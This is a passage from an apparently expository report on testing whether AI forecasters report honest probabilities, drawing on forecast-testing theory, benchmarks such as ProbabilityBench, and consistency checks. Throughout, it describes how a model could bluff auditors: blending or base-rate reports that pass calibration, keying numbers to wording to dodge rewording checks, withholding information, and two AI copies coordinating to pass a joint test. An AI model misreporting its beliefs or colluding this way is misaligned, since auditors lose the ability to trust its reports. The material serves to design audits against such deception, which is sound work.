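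Blending also needs no feedback. If the auditor asked a frozen copy of the blending weather forecaster about the day after the same wet day in 30 fresh sessions, it would report 60% about 20 times and 40% about 10 times. Language models vary somewhat between runs even without blending, so a small spread doesn't prove that a forecaster is blending. A forecaster could also avoid the spread by choosing its number based on an irrelevant detail of the wording, and the auditor would then have to reword the question to detect the blending. If the forecaster instead gives the same number for two kinds of task that it can tell apart, neither repeating nor rewording the question will reveal that it is doing so.

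These results apply to the copy that the auditor tested, assuming it did not recognise the test and change its behaviour. Many deployed systems are not frozen, because they keep a memory between conversations or receive further training. Once a system sees how its forecasts turned out, it can again use later forecasts to offset earlier errors, so good calibration in use becomes weaker evidence of knowledge. An honest system may also be better calibrated with feedback than it was in the audit. If the deployed system will get this feedback, the auditor should run one audit with feedback and one without, and repeat both when the developer changes the weights or the memory.

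## Restricting the probability laws a model may claim

An auditor who asks for a full theory in advance must still accept any theory that might be true, and an ignorant forecaster can exploit that on a record of any fixed length. The auditor can instead decide beforehand on a set of possible probability laws, called a paradigm, and reject forecasts that fit none of them. For a batch of similar coding tasks, the paradigm might contain every law under which the tasks succeed independently and with the same probability. The forecaster could then claim any success rate, but not that every seventh task will fail.

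### A likelihood test that a bluffer passes

In *Testable forecasts*, Pomatto (2021) determines which restrictions help. He starts with a test that lets the forecaster claim any law. The auditor picks a benchmark law $Q$, such as a fair coin, and a number of days $n$. The forecaster announces a law $P$ and passes if $P$ gives the observed record a higher probability than $Q$ does.

An ignorant forecaster can pick one of the $2^n$ possible records at random and announce the benchmark with that record ruled out. This law gives every other record slightly more probability than the benchmark does. Over ten days of a fair coin, the other 1,023 records each get a probability of 1/1,023 instead of 1/1,024. The forecaster fails only if the ruled-out record occurs, so it passes with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$, which is 99.9% over ten days. An honest expert who knows the coin is fair always fails,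 because the expert's law gives every record the same probability as the benchmark does.

The trick requires the announced law to be an odd one, under which the tenth toss is certain to differ from the ruled-out record if the first nine match it. An auditor who accepts only laws that give every toss the same chance of heads would reject it immediately.

### Pomatto's condition and the test it gives

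Pomatto calls a paradigm $\Lambda$ testable if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some test meets three conditions. First, an expert who reports the true law passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if that law is in $\Lambda$. Second, for every bluffing strategy, including randomized ones, the bluffer passes with probability at most $\varepsilon$ under some law in $\Lambda$. Third, the auditor knows in advance how many observations each announced law will need.

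His theorem turns this into a condition on averages. Let $\mu$ be a prior, which gives a weight to each law in the paradigm (or to limits of such laws), and let $Q_\mu$ be the weighted average:

$$Q_\mu(E)=\int P(E)\,d\mu(P).$$

The total variation distance between two laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It runs from 0 for identical laws to 1 for laws that a long enough record would tell apart with certainty. A paradigm is testable exactly when, for every $\varepsilon>0$, some prior satisfies

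$$\lVert Q_\mu-P\rVert\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } P\in\Lambda .$$

Given such a prior, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Build a fictitious Bayesian, a forecaster who starts from the prior $\mu$ and updates it after each outcome.
2. Ask the real forecaster for a law, and reject it if it lies outside the paradigm.
3. Collect the number of outcomes set in advance for that law.
4. Pass the forecaster if its law gave the observed record a higher probability than the fictitious Bayesian did.

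The test works because the records to which $P$ assigns higher probability than $Q_\mu$ does are the ones that best separate the two laws. When the distance is above $1-\varepsilon$, these records have probability above $1-\varepsilon$ under $P$ and below $\varepsilon$ under $Q_\mu$. An expert who honestly announces $P$ therefore passes with probability above $1-\varepsilon$. If the data came from $Q_\mu$, any announced law would pass with probability below $\varepsilon$, and so would a law chosen at random. Since $Q_\mu$ is an average of laws in the paradigm, the bluffer's pass rate must be below $\varepsilon$ under at least one of them.

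Pomatto also shows that likelihood-ratio tests of this kind are the best available in the worst case. Suppose the auditor fixes the number of observations for each law and the lowest acceptable pass rate for an honest expert. Then some likelihood-ratio test minimises the pass rate that a bluffer can guarantee. The auditor may need a different threshold for each law, instead of just checking which likelihood is higher. The result holds even for untestable paradigms, but the test may not be the best one against a particular bluffer.

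### A paradigm that works and two that do not

If the paradigm contains only two laws, like the two weather theories in the previous section, a bluffer can guess right half the time. With 100 clearly different success rates, a guess is right 1% of the time. No finite list is testable in Pomatto's sense, because the bluffer's chance of guessing right never falls to zero. Removing laws from a testable paradigm can therefore make it untestable.

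Now allow every success rate from 0% to 100%, and let the fictitious Bayesian start by treating all of them as equally likely. After $k$ successes in $t$ tasks, it forecasts $(k+1)/(t+2)$. Before the first task, it gives each possible total of successes in $n$ tasks the same probability, $1/(n+1)$. A forecaster who claims a rate of $\theta$ therefore passes if the final total $k$ satisfies

$$\binom{n}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}>\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

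With 100 tasks, a claimed success rate of 70% passes if 61 to 79 tasks succeed. If the true rate is 70%, that happens 96% of the time. The best claim for someone who doesn't know the true rate is 50%, which passes on 21 of the 101 possible totals.

| Tasks | Expert who knows that the rate is 70% | Best bluff, averaged over all rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 3% |

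Pomatto proves the same for weather in which each day's chance of rain depends only on the day before. More generally, a paradigm is testable if the distant past has almost no influence under any of its laws, and if the paradigm contains arbitrarily many laws that disagree completely about the distant future.

Restricting only one day's forecast is not enough. Suppose the auditor permits every law whose first-day chance of rain is below 25% or above 75%, and does not restrict later days. Whatever the prior, a bluffer can take the average law and, if necessary, move its first-day forecast into the permitted range, which takes a shift of little more than 25 points at most. The resulting law is at most about 0.25 from the average, whereas the theorem requires distances close to 1.

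An auditor who trusts a baseline model and permits only small departures from it will also fail. Economists often describe uncertainty this way and measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when two laws are hard to tell apart. If every permitted law lies within a divergence $\alpha$ of the baseline, so does every average of permitted laws, and its distance from the baseline is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\alpha}}$, or about 0.8 for $\alpha=1$. A bluffer can therefore announce the baseline, and the auditor may never detect the bluff from the data.

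### Forecasters who learn as they go

The constant-rate paradigm excludes an honest forecaster that is unsure of the rate and revises its forecasts as results arrive. An auditor could admit such forecasters by permitting every exchangeable process, one in which reordering the outcomes does not change their probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that each such process is equivalent to drawing a success rate from some distribution and then running independent tasks at that rate.

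But the fictitious Bayesian's own forecasts are now permitted, so a bluffer can copy them. Sandroni and Shmaya prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test in this paradigm that honest experts usually pass and that ends after a fixed number of periods. Their nonmanipulable test needs an infinite record. The auditor can use the infinite sequence of forecasts to work out the exact distribution of rates the forecaster started with, and the outcomes to work out the actual rate. The auditor then has to check one announced distribution against one draw from it, and can do this by adapting the test built on listed sequences in the previous section. A long enough finite record lets the auditor estimate the rate as accurately as they like, but that isn't enough to screen out a bluffer.

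Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, propose a test in which the expert must name a date by which it will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction of future frequencies. The test covers processes whose long-run behaviour an observer can learn from data, including the standard ones in statistics. An expert who knows the process can name a suitable date and pass, but an ignorant forecaster cannot manipulate the test. This is probably because, for any date the ignorant forecaster names, some processes in such a broad class take longer to learn. For the same reason, an auditor cannot say beforehand how long the audit will last.

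### An auditor with beliefs of their own

Pomatto's method uses the prior to build the test. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) instead starts with an auditor who already has a prior and forecasts from it. To pass, the expert's forecasts must eventually give the data a higher likelihood than the auditor's do, and they must stay different enough from the auditor's that the sum of squared differences grows without limit. Without the second condition, a bluffer could deviate until a lucky outcome put it ahead and then copy the auditor forever.

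If the data come from a law drawn from the auditor's prior, a bluffer fails with probability one. This is stronger than Pomatto's guarantee, under which each bluffing strategy fails for at least one law. The drawback is that an honest expert may also fail, but only where the auditor would quickly have learned the true probabilities without the expert and so has little need of one.

For tasks with a constant but unknown success rate, the auditor learns slowly enough for an honest expert to pass, but the sum grows very slowly. If the true rate is 70% and the auditor starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the expected sum is about 1.7 after 10,000 tasks and 2.6 after a million. No finite audit could establish that the sum will grow without limit.

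Stewart also questions the impossibility theorem's requirement that a forecaster who reports the true probability law should pass, whatever that law is. An auditor who mainly wants to pass experts and fail bluffers would insist on this only if they were so averse to uncertainty that they worried about every law separately, including laws to which any reasonable prior gives no weight.

### Paying for forecasts instead of grading them

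An auditor could try to screen out ignorant forecasters by offering a risky contract that they would turn down. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) showed that no contract can screen them out if every probability law is possible. In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) found that contracts can if the set of permitted laws has a suitable gap, so that an average of permitted laws may not itself be permitted.

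The one-day restriction under which the pass-or-fail test failed has such a gap. Suppose the auditor pays 200 dollars minus 1,000 times the squared error of the first day's forecast. An expert who knows that the chance of rain is below 25% or above 75% has an expected squared error below 0.1875 and expects to gain at least 12.50 dollars. An ignorant forecaster has a worst-case expected squared error of at least 0.25, whatever it forecasts, and may lose 50 dollars on average. A payment can reward a small difference in accuracy on a single day, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict based on one day must often be wrong. The restriction excludes only experts whose honest forecast would be between 25% and 75%, which is what Babaioff and colleagues mean by paying for valuable experts.

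*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead defines expertise as the ability to find things out. In the paper's example, one of two models of the world is true, and each gives a 75% chance to a different outcome. An expert can run a pilot study that identifies the true model 75% of the time, but a charlatan cannot. Under the proposed contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

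Suppose the payment is 45 dollars, the penalty 100 and the cost of the study 5. A charlatan who finds the two models equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose 5 dollars on average. An expert with the same beliefs can run the study, which cuts the chance of the penalty to 37.5%, and expects to gain 2.50 dollars. Experts with other beliefs also expect to gain or break even, with or without the study. But a charlatan who gives either model more than a 60% chance will accept the contract too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan, because a charlatan may already hold the beliefs that an expert would reach through study. If the expert cannot learn anything new, no contract can separate experts from charlatans.

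This fits a coding agent that can run tests on a patch better than it fits a model that answers from memory. The auditor must know roughly how much the tests improve the forecasts and what they cost. The payment must also matter to whoever accepts the contract. A company selling the agent would presumably care about the payment, but a model might not.

### What the restriction costs

If a paradigm is narrow, the auditor may not need the forecaster. For example, after 1,000 tasks with a constant success rate, the auditor knows the rate to within about 3 percentage points, so the test can show only that the forecaster knew it earlier. But Olszewski and Sandroni describe a testable paradigm that excludes laws with too many forecasts near 50%. In that paradigm, the auditor could not infer the law from the data, so a true expert's theory would be new information.

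A wide paradigm reduces the opposite risk, that an honest expert fails because the truth lies outside it. Pomatto asks how wide a paradigm can be. One answer is to fix a benchmark law and permit every law whose distance from it exceeds $1-\varepsilon$. This paradigm is testable at the level $\varepsilon$, and no larger paradigm that contains it is. But the law under which a given bluff fails may be artificial, such as a process certain to produce one particular sequence. That gives little reassurance to an auditor who thinks such processes unlikely.

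Even in the constant-rate paradigm, a bluffer who claims 70% will usually pass if the true rate is 70%. Pomatto proves that near misses eventually fail, because close to any guess there is a true rate at which that guess fails. This can take a very long record. If the true rate is 69%, a claim of 70% passes about four times in five after 10,000 tasks and almost never after 100,000. By then the test would also fail an honest model that believed the rate was 70%, although few users would mind an error of one point. The theory divides forecasters into those who know the exact law and those who know nothing, but most models are somewhere in between.

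### Paradigms for a general-purpose model

No one has a credible list of the laws that might govern everything people ask a general-purpose model to do, but the auditor can make a simple paradigm true by design. If they draw tasks at random from a large pool and give each to a fresh session of a frozen copy of the model, the outcomes are independent and have the same chance of success, however varied the tasks are. The model's claim is then only about its average success rate on that pool.

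A wider choice is to let the model state a different probability for each task and assume only that the outcomes are independent. By Pomatto's results, this paradigm is testable as long as no forecast is exactly 0% or 100%. The model must give all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. The auditor then compares the likelihood of the outcomes under those forecasts with their likelihood under the fictitious Bayesian, who updates one overall success rate. Pomatto notes that a test with a fixed number of observations needs only the probabilities stated along the way, not forecasts for histories that never happen. Linked tasks, such as two conjectures that must be both true or both false, would violate the independence assumption.

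This test still passes a model that reports only the overall success rate. Pomatto assumes that an informed forecaster is willing to report what it knows, so his guarantees don't cover one that withholds information. The auditor can catch some withholding by giving the fictitious Bayesian more to learn from. Suppose there are 20 visible categories with 50 tasks each, and the success rate is 80% in half of them and 20% in the rest. If the Bayesian learns a separate rate for each category, it will almost certainly beat a forecaster who reports 50% throughout and lose to one who reports the true rates. A model could still hide any information the categories don't capture.

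## Questions that are hard to fake

The tests discussed so far take the questions as given, so the auditor has to guess how much the forecaster could have known. An auditor who writes the questions can draw them from a random process the auditor has built, and so know the exact probability behind each one. The auditor can also choose questions whose answers are very hard to compute but easy to check, so that a forecaster who knows nothing can't bluff.

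### Questions with a known probability

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three simulated worlds. In each, a model reads a short memo and states the probability that a paper will be accepted, a company will default, or an AI worker has leaked a secret. A fixed rule determines the outcome, but the memo leaves out some of the facts the rule uses. The exact probability of a "yes" is the total probability, given the memo, of the possible hidden facts that would lead to one.

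The leak world is the easiest to calculate. The worker files each report under a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, it replaces one letter with a confidential one, at a position that depends on the type of report. The memo shows the identifier and narrows the confidential letter down to $m$ possibilities. If the letter at that position is not among them, there was no leak. If it is, either the worker put it there or it matches by chance, which happens in a fraction $m/26$ of innocent identifiers. The probability of a leak is therefore

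$$\frac{1}{1+m/26}=\frac{26}{26+m},$$

which is 76.5% with eight possible letters, 86.7% with four and 96.3% with one.

When the auditor knows the true probability $p$, they can compare it directly with the report $q$. Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is how much worse the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is than that of someone who states the truth. In the earlier weather example, it separates three forecasters who all pass a calibration test.

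| Report | Long-run calibration error | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| True: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Blended: 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.173 |
| Base rate: always 50% | 0 | 0.193 |

The auditor doesn't need any outcomes for this comparison, so random variation doesn't obscure small errors. In the basic audit, the auditor needed about 530 answers to detect that events given an 80% probability happen 75% of the time. In a simulated world, the auditor can see that gap in a single answer.

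Estimating the lowest possible error rate from outcomes is much less reliable. Dai and colleagues tried two standard methods in the peer-review and credit worlds. Even with 4,000 cases, the estimated range often lay entirely above the true value.

### Results from ProbabilityBench

The researchers gave 16 models 25 memos with known outcomes and asked about 900 new ones in each world. Eight were ordinary language models and eight were "decision models", which return a probability instead of text. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest in the other two worlds. The decision models were much cheaper and usually offered the best accuracy for their price.

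More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the decision model Jev's average divergence fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50. GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411, although its response to extra examples varied a lot between runs. Forecasting the overall acceptance rate of 24% for every paper would have given a divergence of about 0.36, which is better than Luna's result with 50 examples.

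None of this shows that Luna was dishonest. The researchers did not tell the models the rules, so a gap between a model's report and the truth may come from ignorance or poor reasoning. A model may also hold reasonable beliefs about real peer review that don't fit a world whose numbers the researchers chose.

To test for honesty, the auditor has to make sure the model knows the probability, for example by stating the rule in the prompt. But then the questions partly test arithmetic. Dai and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier benchmark, BLInD, which states the underlying probabilities and so measures reasoning rather than a model's own uncertainty. An auditor could separate dishonesty from arithmetic mistakes by asking the same questions with and without giving the model a stake in the answer. Arithmetic mistakes should be about equally common in both versions, and should not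 favour the reports that benefit the model.

Researchers can also use known probabilities to detect a forecaster who has seen the answers. In another experiment, they gave coding agents the test answers and told them to write programs as accurate as possible on that test. One program for the leak world contained a list of eleven innocent identifiers that matched by chance. It was right about all 500 memos, but nobody using only the memos could expect to be right more than 98.2% of the time. Under the true probabilities, its expected accuracy was 96.2%, because it answered "no leak" in eleven cases where a leak was 96.3% likely.

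An agent that wasn't given the answers worked out the hidden rule from 50 examples, but its program reports a 100% chance of a leak after every match instead of 96.3%. The agent was told to maximise yes-or-no accuracy, and this exaggeration doesn't reduce it. An auditor should therefore check what a model was asked to optimise before treating a gap between the reported and correct probabilities as a misreport.

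The memos follow fixed templates, so a model could learn to recognise them. Honest answers about invented companies are weak evidence that the model will answer honestly about real ones, especially if it gains something from its answers about the real ones.

### A test based on factoring

The minimax proof shows that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing almost any test, but not that anyone could compute it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed a test that runs quickly but for which computing such a strategy is probably infeasible.

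The forecaster predicts a sequence of zeros and ones. The auditor reads the finished sequence as a number followed by a list of possible prime factors, and then applies three rules:

1. If the list is not the correct factorisation of the number, pass the forecaster.
2. If it is correct, multiply the relevant daily forecasts to find the probability that the forecaster gave to these factors once the number was known.
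3. Fail the forecaster if that probability is below $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the sequence encodes 3,233 and then its factors, 61 and 53, which together take twelve binary digits. A forecaster who says 50% for each of those twelve digits gives the correct factors a probability of 1 in 4,096, so fails if $\varepsilon$ is 5%.

A forecaster who reports the true probabilities rarely fails. Let $p_m$ be the true probability that the sequence starts with the number $m$, and $q_m$ the probability that the correct factors then follow. The forecaster fails only if the factors appear when $q_m$ is below $\varepsilon$, and the total probability of that is

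$$\sum_{m:\,q_m<\varepsilon}p_m q_m<\varepsilon .$$

Now suppose the process always gives the correct factors after the number. To pass for every number, an ignorant forecaster must give those factors a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. Anyone could then use the forecaster to factor numbers by drawing digits at random according to its forecasts and multiplying to check the result. With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, sixty attempts would find the factors about 95% of the time. A fast strategy for passing the test would therefore provide a fast method of factoring. Fortnow and Vohra assume that no such method exists, and much commercial cryptography relies on the same assumption. The auditor's work is quick, because multiplying numbers and checking whether they are prime are both easy.

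A second test uses a weaker and therefore safer assumption. Its sequence encodes a conversation in which a powerful "prover" convinces a checker that a statement is true by answering random questions. A forecaster that can pass the test could take the prover's place, and so could solve any problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. These problems include factoring and many that researchers think are harder.

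The factoring test is still a poor test of honesty. Ordinary data, such as records of weather or software repairs, will practically never encode the factors of a large number, so every forecaster passes. An honest forecaster can fail on the artificial process, because once the number is known, the true probability of each remaining digit is 0% or 100%, and a model that cannot factor the number doesn't know which. The test identifies forecasters who have or can compute the factors, whether or not they are honest.

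Its protection also depends on how much computing power the model has. Fortnow and Vohra prove, without assuming anything about factoring, that for any limit on computing time there is a test that every ignorant forecaster within the limit will eventually fail on some process. But running this test takes more computing time than the limit allows the forecasters. An outside auditor will rarely have more computing power than the developer of an advanced model, so a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check is more useful.

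### Which bluffs are cheap

Calibration tests offer no such protection. Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, note that researchers have found fast strategies for passing all of them, and describe a simple, related test. The auditor gives a penalty point when the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of 50%, and a credit otherwise. The forecaster keeps separate totals of net penalties for its high and low forecasts. If the totals are 6 for high forecasts and 2 for low ones, it says 25% with probability 6/8 and 75% with probability 2/8. This shifts its forecasts away from the side where it has made more errors, and in the long run the penalties do not significantly exceed the credits.

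For an arbitrary test, the forecaster may have no such shortcut. If the test ends after a fixed number of days, a computer could in principle try every strategy on a fine enough grid and check each against every possible sequence, but 1,000 days of rain or no rain have about $10^{301}$ possible sequences. If the test has no end, the first forecast must already fit a plan that works for every later day, and in general no program can find such a plan.

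Hu and Shmaya use this to construct a test that no computer program is guaranteed to pass, even with unlimited time and memory. For each possible forecasting program, they find a sequence to which the program assigns a very low probability. If one of these sequences occurs, the auditor rejects any forecaster who had given it a very low probability. The auditor's calculation is fast, and the thresholds are low enough that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities rarely fails. But each program is guaranteed to be vulnerable only on a sequence chosen to defeat it, so a bluffer may still pass on ordinary data.

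*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (V'yugin, 2008) proves a similar result for calibration itself. As an earlier section explained, an ignorant forecaster can pass any given infinite list of calibration checks together. But no computer program is guaranteed to pass every check that a computer can carry out. V'yugin constructed a random generator whose output very probably makes every forecasting program fail at least one such check. For each program, a computable rule selects days on which either its forecasts below 50% or its forecasts of 50% or more are miscalibrated. The resulting error, averaged over all days, does not settle below 1/16, or about 6 percentage points.

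The generator sometimes inserts a stretch of outcomes, calculated from the record so far, that often contradict a particular program's forecasts. A rule that repeats the calculation can select the days in that stretch. But the rule differs from program to program, and the auditor would need to know which one to use. The result is also compatible with strategies that achieve plain calibration with little computation, because those strategies have to pass only the checks the auditor has chosen.

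All these results depend on outcomes being hard to predict. *Can theories be tested?* (Chung, Lui and Pass, 2013) proved that if a fast program generates the outcomes, a fast but uninformed forecaster can pass every fast test that informed forecasters usually pass. Limits on computing power then give the auditor no more protection than under the original theorem.

Fortnow and Vohra describe a process that seems to be an exception to this result, even though it is easy to run. It picks two large primes at random, reveals their product and then reveals the primes. Passing the factoring test on this process would require factoring such products, which would break many current cryptosystems. The process is probably an exception because it keeps the primes secret at first, so nobody can quickly compute the next probability from the public record alone. An auditor who wants to rely on computational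 difficulty should therefore build a secret into the questions.

### Forecasts that a limited auditor cannot refute

The medical board in the earlier example from Dwork and colleagues passes a program if its tests cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones. For a patient $i$, let $o^*$ be the real outcome and $\tilde o$ one simulated from the predicted probability $\tilde p$. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if every test $A$ in a chosen class gives a "yes", written as 1, about equally often for both:

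$$\Big|\Pr[A(i,o^*;\tilde p)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde o;\tilde p)=1]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

When the tests can see the patients, outcomes and recorded predictions, this condition is closely equivalent to calibration within many overlapping groups of patients.

Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell them apart. A program that predicts 50% for everyone meets the definition, even though 50% is wrong for every patient. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a predictor can be an incorrect model of the world and still pass every efficient test.

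An auditor who can question the program can check more than their own computing power would allow. As the section on frozen copies described, this access can force a program to be much larger than the tests it has to pass. The proof uses a series of increasingly hard yes-or-no questions about networks of people. Each answer depends on the number of groups of a given size in which everyone knows everyone else. To count groups of five, the auditor can go through the people one by one and ask the program how many groups of four are among each person's acquaintances. If the program answers the easier questions correctly, the auditor can use those answers to check the harder ones. The best available methods for counting large groups directly are believed to take far longer than this check.

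This approach can expose a program that lacks the answers, but it gives less protection against one that withholds them. Suppose a model with more computing power than the auditor can tell which patients will survive. It can still report 50% for everyone and pass the auditor's tests. An auditor who built the process and kept the key to the two groups would know that the true probabilities were 0% and 100%. But to call the 50% a misreport, the auditor would also need evidence that the model could distinguish the groups.

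## Comparing answers with other answers

An auditor often has to use questions about processes whose true probabilities nobody knows. The auditor can then compare the model's answers with a second forecaster's predictions of the same events, or with the model's own answers to logically linked questions. The tests for two forecasters below need outcomes, but linked questions can reveal errors even when outcomes are late or never come.

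### A likelihood contest

The auditor can compare two forecasters by multiplying the probabilities each one gave to the observed outcomes and picking the forecaster with the larger product. An earlier section used this test with a fictitious Bayesian as the opponent. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies it with two real forecasters.

In the weather example, an informed forecaster says 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one, while a rival always says 50%. Suppose that 8 of the next 10 days repeat the previous day's weather. The informed forecaster gave this record a probability of $0.8^8\times0.2^2$, or about 0.0067, and the rival gave it $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The informed forecaster's probability is 6.9 times the rival's, and after 30 days with the same share of repeats it would be about 320 times the rival's.

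The rival can get ahead by luck, but probably not far. If one forecaster states the true probabilities, the chance that the other's product is ever 20 times larger is at most 5%, whatever the other's strategy. The main result of *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) is that an uninformed forecaster will probably lose unless its forecasts are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods. That number does not depend on the forecaster's strategy, so the auditor can work out in advance how long the contest must last.

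Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a second forecaster gets around the impossibility theorem. Suppose nature tosses a coin each day to set the chance of rain at 80% or 20%. To anyone who doesn't see the tosses, this is the same as a 50% chance every day. A lone forecaster who says 50% is stating a true law, so a test that rarely rejects the truth will rarely reject this forecaster. The minimax proofs rely on the fact that, whatever mixture of laws nature uses, an ignorant forecaster can announce their average. If a second forecaster knows how each toss landed, its forecasts of 80% and 20% will beat the constant 50%, so announcing the average is no longer enough to pass.

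Kavaler and Smorodinsky later started from three axioms that any ranking of two forecasters should satisfy. They found that essentially only one test, closely related to the likelihood ratio, satisfies all three. If the two forecasters differ enough, the test identifies the informed one within a fixed time, to any desired precision.

The contest always has a winner, even when neither forecaster is informed. Suppose it rains on 60% of days, and one forecaster always says 50% while the other always says 90%. The first wins without knowing the base rate. Feinberg and Stewart note that a purely comparative test cannot stop ignorant forecasters from manipulating it together. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) also study this kind of test in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*. Winning is therefore evidence of knowledge only if the auditor has another reason to think that one of the forecasters is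 informed.

The auditor also needs to see the outcomes that both forecasters predicted. An engineer who applies one of two patches never learns whether the other would have worked. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* examines whether an observer who sees only the chosen option's outcome can tell if the decision-maker or an adviser is better informed. If the adviser always recommended the patch that the engineer didn't apply, the observer could never test those recommendations.

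### Cross-calibration

Feinberg and Stewart propose a test that both forecasters can fail. The auditor divides the probability scale into bands and groups the days by the pair of forecasts. A forecaster passes if, in every group that keeps growing, the frequency of the event settles within the band that forecaster chose. If one forecaster keeps saying 40% on days when the other says 30%, at least one of them will fail, because the event cannot happen at both rates.

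Suppose that the informed weather forecaster takes this test with the blending forecaster, who also knows the true chances but says 60% or 40%. Over 900 days, the expected results are:

| Informed forecaster | Blending forecaster | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| 80% | 40% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 20% | 60% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

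The blending forecaster passes an ordinary calibration test, but in the joint test it is wrong by 20 or 40 points in every row. Calibeating used yesterday's weather to expose the same blending, but the joint test doesn't require the auditor to know which public information matters. Like calibeating, the joint test doesn't prove that the forecaster withheld anything.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who states the true probabilities passes the test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. When such a forecaster takes part, any given strategy for an ignorant forecaster fails with probability one, except under a topologically small set of true laws. This is because two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts fall in the same or neighbouring bands on all but finitely many days.

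An ignorant forecaster may manage this by imitating an informed one. In the model, forecasters announce their numbers at the same time but see one another's earlier forecasts. After watching the informed forecaster for a few days, the ignorant one could learn to say 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. An auditor who wants to know what each forecaster knew at the start should therefore keep them from seeing one another's forecasts.

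Cross-calibration also needs more data than the likelihood contest. Its guarantees hold approximately on a finite record, but no single record length is enough against every strategy. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of forecasters. Two forecasters with ten bands each produce up to 100 groups, and three produce up to 1,000.

### When the second forecaster is a copy

Checking an AI model's answer against another copy of the model adds little. Two copies with the same settings give the same forecasts, so the likelihood contest ends in a tie and cross-calibration becomes an ordinary calibration test. Even if the copies' answers vary, they are likely to share errors. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, agents that reviewed patches written by the same model were badly overconfident. Models from different developers may also share errors if they learned from similar data.

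Ignorant forecasters might also coordinate. Feinberg and Stewart try to prevent this with a stricter test. In the ordinary version, a frequency of exactly 50% counts as correct for forecasts in either the 40–50% or the 50–60% band. The strict version assigns each boundary to only one band. They prove that two ignorant forecasters who randomise independently then have no chance of both passing, except on a topologically small set of outcome sequences. But an informed forecaster may now fail, for instance when the true probabilities rise towards a boundary without reaching it.

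The proof fails if the forecasters can coordinate their random choices, because they can then "act as one". Human experts would have to communicate to do this, but two AI models might not, since they could compute the same apparently random number from the question's wording.

A topologically small set can also include the cases that matter most in practice. If each task independently has a 75% chance of success, the long-run success rate will be 75% with probability one, yet the set of sequences with that success rate is topologically small. Two models that state 75% for every task will pass the strict test together, and they can settle on the base rate without a secret agreement. Two informed models that both gain from vagueness could do the same.

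A second forecaster is most useful when it comes from a different source, cannot see the first one's reports, and gains only from being accurate. It must also know about as much as the first, which may be hard to arrange if the audited model is the most capable one available.

### Linked questions and a sure gain

Disagreement between forecasters can reveal error before any outcomes are known. Suppose two forecasters predict the same large set of events, and their forecasts average 40% and 30%. Whatever the true frequency is, the errors in their averages must add up to at least 10 percentage points. The auditor can apply the same reasoning to a single model by asking it two questions whose answers constrain each other.

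If a model gives an event a probability of 70% and its negation 45%, the two add up to 115%. Suppose the model would trade tickets at prices that match these probabilities. A trader sells it one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for $0.45 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.15 and pays out exactly $1, for a sure gain of $0.15. If the probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets from the model instead. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Coherent answers, which all fit a single probability distribution, allow no Dutch book.

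The gain of 0.15 measures how far the sum is from 100%, but the same distance can be more serious near the ends of the scale. Paleka and colleagues, whose consistency checks came up in the section on frozen copies, therefore imagine a market maker that charges logarithmic prices. If the model states $p$ for an event and $q$ for its negation, the trader's largest guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

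Answers of 70% and 45% give a profit of 0.024. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.010, the threshold for counting a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a sum of 100% by 10 points, but they give a profit of 0.057.

### What the experiments found

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models that people can no longer grade. Their clearest example was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. In positions where rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing about the game, doing so sometimes moved the program's estimate of the winning chances by as much as 69 points. Large contradictions were rare, but a search designed to provoke them found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

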